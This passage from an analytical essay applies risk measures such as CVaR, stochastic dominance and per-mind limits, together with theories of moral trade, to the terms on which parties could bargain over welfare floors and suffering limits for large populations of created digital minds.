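Keeney's proof assumes independent risks. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that correlation can strengthen the conflict or remove it. In the paper's example, two people start with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, and a policy change then gives each a risk of 3/8. Expected deaths stay at 0.75.

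| Arrangement | Probability that both die |
|---|---|
| Unequal risks, independent | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, independent | 14.1% |
| Equal risks, always die together | 37.5% |
| Equal risks, never die together | 0% |

With a billion minds, the conflict Keeney found is small. If 1,000 known minds are certain to fall, the total is exactly 1,000. If the builder instead spreads that danger equally and independently across all the minds, as in design A, the total has a standard deviation of only about 32. Most parties would accept that much extra uncertainty so that no mind is singled out.

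The serious danger comes from correlation. Bernard and colleagues prove that, for fixed individual risks, deaths are most catastrophic when the risks are as closely correlated as possible. Design B is the extreme case, and moving from A to B makes a catastrophe possible without making the risks any more equal. A builder might end up with B while trying to treat all minds alike, because running them on the same program is an easy way to equalise their risks. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which would reduce differences between drivers' accident risks, but a software bug in it could crash every car on the same day.

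### What a per-mind limit leaves out

The per-mind limit most closely matches these concerns about individuals. It prevents a builder from justifying a higher risk to one mind by adding happy minds, and from concentrating the risk on a few known minds. A limit on total expected suffering allows both. But the complaints Frick describes grow with the size of the harm. The per-mind limit ignores that size unless the parties add a stricter limit for torment.

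Limits on S or K don't take consent into account. Minds cannot consent to their own creation, but a running mind could consent to a risky update, and its risk would count the same whether or not anyone had asked. S also excludes any harm that consists in being exposed to a risk. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) discusses the view that imposing a risk is wrong because the risk is itself a harm, for instance because it sets back a person's interest in autonomy. On that view, design B harms a billion minds even if none of them falls below the floor.

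The formulas also leave out who benefits. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* notes that a small group often bears the risk of large projects such as power plants while a different group gets the benefit. A population of minds that works for its owners could be in the same position, and its distribution of suffering could still be identical to that of a population run for its own sake.

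The parties also decide on the risk before any of the minds exist. The growth-oriented party decides and benefits while others bear the danger, a combination that Knutsson finds especially hard to justify. The suffering-focused party may bargain in the minds' interests, but its agreement does not replace their consent.

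## Which terms a suffering-focused party could accept

A bargain over a welfare floor is a form of moral trade, which *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's main example, Victoria wants fewer animals to suffer. Her friend Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

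Ord compares every deal with a default, which is what happens if nobody trades. A party that is free to refuse will accept only deals it considers at least as good as the default. For a welfare floor, the default is the no-agreement baseline. A party that cares only about suffering may therefore welcome a floor that permits some suffering if others would otherwise build minds carelessly. If nobody would otherwise build any minds, the party should ask for something in return for accepting that floor.

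A suffering-focused party may place little value on an offer to create happy minds. Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a choice between flying to an empty planet to create a million happy beings and flying to another to help 1,000 miserable ones, and expects many people to help the 1,000. Knutsson and Vinding go further and find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. The growth-oriented party could offer such people more by reducing suffering elsewhere.

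Ord regards lack of trust as the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Each side needs to know that the other is keeping its promise, which inspections or money held in escrow can help to ensure. Each also needs to know what the other would have done without the deal, which is much harder to establish. A builder who always intended to run design A could announce plans for design C and demand concessions for giving them up. Ord warns of a similar incentive for someone who doesn't care about animals to start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. The suffering-focused party can protect itself by setting the baseline according to what builders were doing before the talks began. Short agreements also help, because what a builder would have done is easier to judge over a year than over a century.

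### The worst distribution that a limit permits

A party that signs a limit accepts every design that meets it, and the builder then chooses among those designs. Like Basak and Shapiro's investor, the builder may leave the worst futures unprotected if that is the cheapest way to comply. A cautious party should therefore judge a limit by the worst distribution it permits. If ρ is the party's own measure of badness and S₀ is total suffering in the baseline, the party can sign when

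max ρ(S) ≤ ρ(S₀), with the maximum taken over all distributions of S that meet the limit.

For a party that measures badness by expected suffering, a limit of b on CVaR permits an expectation of at most b, which occurs if every future contains exactly b units. A limit of ε on the probability that S exceeds s is much weaker. The builder can let suffering reach s in every future that counts as compliant and the physical maximum, M, in the others, so expected suffering can be as high as

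(1 − ε) × s + ε × M.

With s at 1,000, ε at one in a million and M at a trillion, this is about a million units. If M is infinite, the limit puts no bound on expected suffering.

The table gives the worst values for a billion minds that can each suffer at most 1,000 units, assuming that only fallen minds suffer and that they suffer for their whole lives. Each column shows the worst case for a different party, so the values in a single row may come from different designs.

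| Limit | E[S] | CVaR at 99% | E[K] | Probability that any mind falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-mind, one in a million | 1 million | 100 million | 1,000 | 100% |
| Any-mind, one in a million | 1 million | 100 million | 1,000 | one in a million |
| VaR, more than 1,000 units with probability at most one in a million | about 1 million | about 100 million | about 2,000 | 100% |
| Expected suffering, 1,000 units | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
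| CVaR at 99%, 100,000 units | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |

Without a cap on depth, the per-mind, any-mind and VaR limits would permit infinite expected suffering and infinite CVaR. The other two limits don't need the cap, but nobody could verify them without it.

A party that uses this test can reject a deal that would be good for it. If it knows what the main safeguards cost, it can predict which compliant designs the builder might choose and consider only those. It can then accept a looser limit, but it bears the loss if the prediction is wrong.

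### What each party could sign

A party that minimises expected suffering can sign a cap of b on E[S], or a CVaR limit of b, if it expects at least b units without the deal. It should refuse a 99 per cent CVaR limit of 100,000 if it expects only 50,000 units without the deal, even though that limit may look strict to someone worried about disasters. It can sign a probability limit if M is low enough. If it expects 10,000 units without a deal, for example, the VaR limit in the table is acceptable if M is at most about 9 billion units. The party would still object that a cap gives the builder no reason to reduce expected suffering below b.

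If the party also values happiness, it may accept some suffering even when the baseline contains none. Suppose it takes 1,000 flourishing lives to make up for one unit of suffering. A billion flourishing minds then make up for a million units, so design A is easily acceptable and design C just breaks even. But many people seem to value each further increase in happiness less. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a civilisation of ten billion people who never suffer. It expects that most people would not want to multiply that population by a billion if everyone then had some moments of strong suffering. But most people would say that adding more suffering beings is equally bad however many already exist. A party with these values might accept a rate cap for a billion minds and reject the same rate for a trillion.

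A cap on expected suffering is not enough for a party averse to catastrophe, because a cap of b permits a CVaR of b/(1 − β). At the 99.9999 per cent level, a cap of 1,000 permits a CVaR of a billion units. If the party cares about that level, it should sign a CVaR limit there, set no higher than the baseline's CVaR. It would still object that the limit treats a rarer but proportionally larger disaster as equally bad. A party that squares total suffering also has to limit M, the maximum possible suffering, because a cap of b on E[S] permits an average square of up to b × M. With b at 1,000 and M at a trillion, that is as bad as the certainty of about 32 million units. Reducing M to a billion lowers the figure to a million.

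A party that dislikes risk has a stronger reason to bargain. Tomasik compares compromise to insurance because it replaces a chance of total defeat with a moderate result.

Which limit a lexical party could accept depends on what it wants to minimise. If it wants to minimise the probability that any mind falls, it can accept an any-mind limit with ε no higher than the baseline probability. Most of the other limits in the table would not help it, because they permit a design in which some mind always falls. If it wants to minimise the expected number of fallen minds, it can accept a per-mind limit combined with a cap on population, because E[K] is then at most ε × N. It would also want a separate, stricter limit for torment, and it would regard any remaining falls as a loss that no number of happy minds can outweigh.

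Tomasik reports that offering people money to violate a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another. A growth-oriented party that expects a thousand minds to fall below the floor would therefore do better to offer to prevent more than a thousand comparable cases elsewhere than to offer money.

Parties concerned with imposed risk would object to that exchange because the minds that fall below the floor are not the ones it helps. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a related example. Someone at the beach may walk over hot sand for the pleasure of a swim. But if a computer creates painful moments on hot sand and happy moments of swimming, with no memory connecting them, it is unclear what it would mean for the pain to be "worth it".

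A suffering-focused party could accept a limit on each mind's risk of falling below the welfare floor, given that the mind exists, if the terms also set a stricter limit for torment and a duty to rescue minds that fall below the floor. A cap on expected suffering alone would not satisfy this party, because the builder could concentrate the risk on a few known minds. Even with the per-mind limit, the party would still object that the minds never consented and that somebody else profits.

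Whether a suffering-focused party can accept a deal also depends on what the deal requires it to do. Ord notes that people with moral side constraints can't agree to do anything they consider forbidden, but may still persuade others to do less of it. Someone who thinks it wrong to build minds that might suffer could therefore pay a builder to add safeguards, but refuse to invest in the project or certify it as acceptable.

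| Party | Limit it could sign | Condition | Remaining objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises expected suffering | cap on E[S] | b no higher than the baseline's E[S] | no reward for doing better than b |
| Averse to catastrophe | CVaR at a high confidence level | b no higher than the baseline's CVaR at that level | a rarer, larger disaster can count the same |
| Lexical, minimises the chance of any fall | any-mind limit | ε no higher than the baseline probability | any remaining chance of a fall |
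| Lexical, minimises the number of falls | per-mind limit and a cap on N | ε × N no higher than the baseline's E[K] | every remaining fall |
| Concerned with imposed risk | per-mind limit, given existence, and a duty to rescue | a stricter limit for torment, and no increase in severe suffering over the baseline | lack of consent, and profit for others |

### Comparing the whole tail with the baseline

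Parties that disagree about the right confidence level can compare a deal with the baseline at all of them. If both distributions have a finite mean, then

CVaR_β(S) ≤ CVaR_β(S₀) for every β

holds exactly when

E[g(S)] ≤ E[g(S₀)] for every increasing convex function g.

A function g is increasing and convex if more suffering is never better and each extra unit is at least as bad as the one before. Expected suffering, squared totals and exponential functions all fit. A deal that passes at every confidence level is therefore acceptable to every party that measures badness with an increasing convex function. It also passes under mixed CVaR, which is a weighted average of CVaRs.

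*Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (Guéant, 2026) states this equivalence for financial losses. *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński) proves the corresponding result for gains, where economists call the relation second-degree stochastic dominance. Both papers connect it to the expected excess over a level c, E[(S − c)⁺]. If this excess is no higher in the deal than in the baseline for every c, then by Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula the deal's CVaR is no higher at any β. The expected value of any increasing convex curve is also no higher, because such a curve can be built from these excesses plus a constant.

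Suppose the baseline has a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 units of suffering and a proposed deal has a 20 per cent chance of 400 units, with no suffering otherwise in either case.

| Measure | Deal | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering | 80 | 100 |
| CVaR at 80% | 400 | 500 |
| CVaR at 85% | 400 | about 667 |
| CVaR at 95% | 400 | 1,000 |
| Average of S² | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| VaR at 85% | 400 | 0 |
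| Probability of any suffering | 20% | 10% |

The deal passes the CVaR test at every confidence level. Checking 0 and 80 per cent is enough to show this because the deal has only two possible totals. VaR at 85 per cent ranks the baseline as better, which illustrates Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's point that a single quantile can contradict dominance.

*A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) gives another way to understand the result. It shows that one can turn the better distribution into the worse one by making additions that average zero or more, however far into the bad tail one looks. Here, tossing a coin in each future where the deal causes 400 units turns the deal into the baseline. Heads raises the total to 1,000 and tails lowers it to zero, an average addition of 100 units.

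Among the three designs, A passes the test against B, and B passes against C. A and B have the same expected suffering and the same maximum of a billion units. B puts all of its suffering at that maximum, so no distribution with the same mean and maximum can have a higher CVaR at any level. Anyone who uses an increasing convex measure should therefore accept a deal that replaces B with A. But a lexical party that minimises the chance of any fall would reject it, just as it would reject the deal in the coin toss example. Dominance also depends only on total suffering, so it doesn't account for objections to who bears the risk.

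Many reasonable deals fail the test. For example, a deal that causes 101 units for certain has a far lower 95 per cent CVaR than the baseline, but its expected suffering is one unit higher. The parties then have no common verdict and have to return to their own measures. If they have different baselines, the deal has to pass against each one.

The test is useless if expected suffering is infinite on both sides, because every CVaR is then infinite too. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) shows that a standard condition for convex order can then hold automatically, so it no longer guarantees the ordering.

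Guéant identifies another difficulty for a party that counts torment and milder pain separately. With two or more quantities, comparing every weighted sum of them is generally not enough to establish convex order, the version of the relation for distributions with equal means. In one of his examples, X is equally likely to be at the midpoint of any side of a triangle, while Y is at the centre with probability one half and otherwise at a random corner. Y is at least as spread out as X in every weighted sum of the two coordinates. Yet a convex measure of distance that equals 0 at the centre and 1 on the edges averages 1 for X and one half for Y, so Y does not rank above X in convex order.

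Parties could write the whole comparison into a contract by requiring the builder's CVaR to stay at or below the baseline's at every level. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński warn that such comparisons are hard to compute because they involve a continuum of objectives. *Duality between coherent risk measures and stochastic dominance constraints in risk-averse optimization* (2008) connects them to a simpler problem that trades off an average against a coherent risk measure. This problem is the dual of optimising under a dominance constraint, with a penalty in place of the constraint. The parties could use a few CVaR limits as an approximation, though this would leave gaps between the chosen levels.

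### A combined clause

A contract can include several limits at once. For a population of a billion minds, the parties might agree on these terms:

- Expected suffering is at most 1,000 units.
- CVaR at 99.9999 per cent is at most 2 million units.
- Each mind that exists has at most a one-in-a-million chance of falling.
- No mind can suffer more than 10 units, because an automatic shutdown stops it first.

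| Term | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering | 1,000, passes | 1,000, passes | 1 million, fails |
| CVaR at 99.9999% | about 1,156, passes | 1 billion, fails | 1 trillion, fails |
| Risk per mind | one in a million, passes | one in a million, passes | one in a million, passes |
| Greatest depth | 1 unit, passes | 1 unit, passes | 1,000 units, fails |

The builder of B can comply by dividing the minds into 1,000 groups with independent faults, which lowers CVaR to about 1.5 million units. The builder of C can comply by setting a shutdown at 10 units, making the fault one-tenth as likely and dividing the minds into 10,000 independent groups. These changes lower expected suffering to 1,000 units and CVaR to about 1.5 million. The clause leaves out an any-mind limit because it would discourage both builders from separating the minds.

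Under these terms, the worst case for both expected suffering and the tail is a one-in-2,000 chance of 2 million units. A disaster that causes the physical maximum of 10 billion units can have a probability of at most one in five billion, whereas the cap on expected suffering alone would allow one in ten million.

A party that minimises expected suffering can accept the terms if its baseline contains at least 1,000 expected units of suffering. A party averse to catastrophe can accept them if its baseline's CVaR at 99.9999 per cent is at least 2 million. The per-mind limit keeps the expected number of minds that fall below the floor at or below 1,000, which may satisfy a lexical party that wants to minimise that number. The terms don't protect a party that minimises the probability of any fall, because they permit a design in which some mind is certain to fall. A party concerned with imposed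 risk would ask for a duty to rescue and a stricter limit for torment.

The cap on depth also makes a small pilot project easier to check. A pilot with 200,000 minds can cause at most 2 million units, so it meets the CVaR limit whatever its faults. With 100 minds, the maximum is 1,000 units, so the pilot also meets the cap on expected suffering. Both conclusions depend on the shutdown working. Verifying the per-mind limit would still take about 3 million independent lives without a fall.

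### The growth-oriented party's counter-offer

The growth-oriented party will probably object mainly to the cost. If one version of the program costs 100 million dollars to develop, that is 10 cents per mind for a billion minds, but developing 1,000 versions separately would cost 100 dollars per mind. The party may also object to automatic shutdown. If the monitor wrongly flags one healthy mind in ten thousand, it will interrupt 100,000 good lives to catch about a thousand falls in design A. A fixed total would also require the builder to keep making minds safer as the population grows.

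It would probably offer to keep the depth cap and the per-mind limit, replace the total with a rate of one millionth of a unit per mind, and lower the confidence level from 99.9999 to 99 per cent. Lowering the confidence level removes all the protection that the CVaR limit provides. With a billion minds, the rate keeps expected suffering at or below 1,000 units, so CVaR at 99 per cent can't exceed 100,000 units. A limit of 2 million at that level has no effect, and design B complies again without any separation. A party that minimises expected suffering loses nothing from this change while the population stays at a billion, but a party averse to catastrophe loses the protection it bargained for.

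The growth-oriented party could also ask the suffering-focused party to give something up in return for the safeguards. Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians might give up stars and planets they would otherwise have had some chance of controlling, in exchange for others using slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer. How much either side can demand depends on its power. In one of his examples, animal welfarists have a 20 per cent chance of winning outright and deep ecologists 80 per cent, so without a deal they expect 20 and 80 points. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here gives them about 34 and 88 points. A weak suffering-focused party can likewise hope to do better than it would without a deal, but not to get the terms it would choose alone.

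Some growth-oriented parties might not want a deal. For example, someone who values a population by the square of its size would prefer an even chance of controlling everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

If both sides want a deal, they could let the cap on total suffering rise as the population grows, provided that the growth-oriented party prevents more suffering elsewhere than the increase permits. With a trillion minds, the proposed rate allows 999,000 more expected units than the original cap, so the growth-oriented party would have to prevent more than 999,000 units elsewhere. A party that minimises expected suffering should accept this if it can verify the reduction. One averse to catastrophe would also insist on keeping the CVaR limit at 99.9999 per cent.
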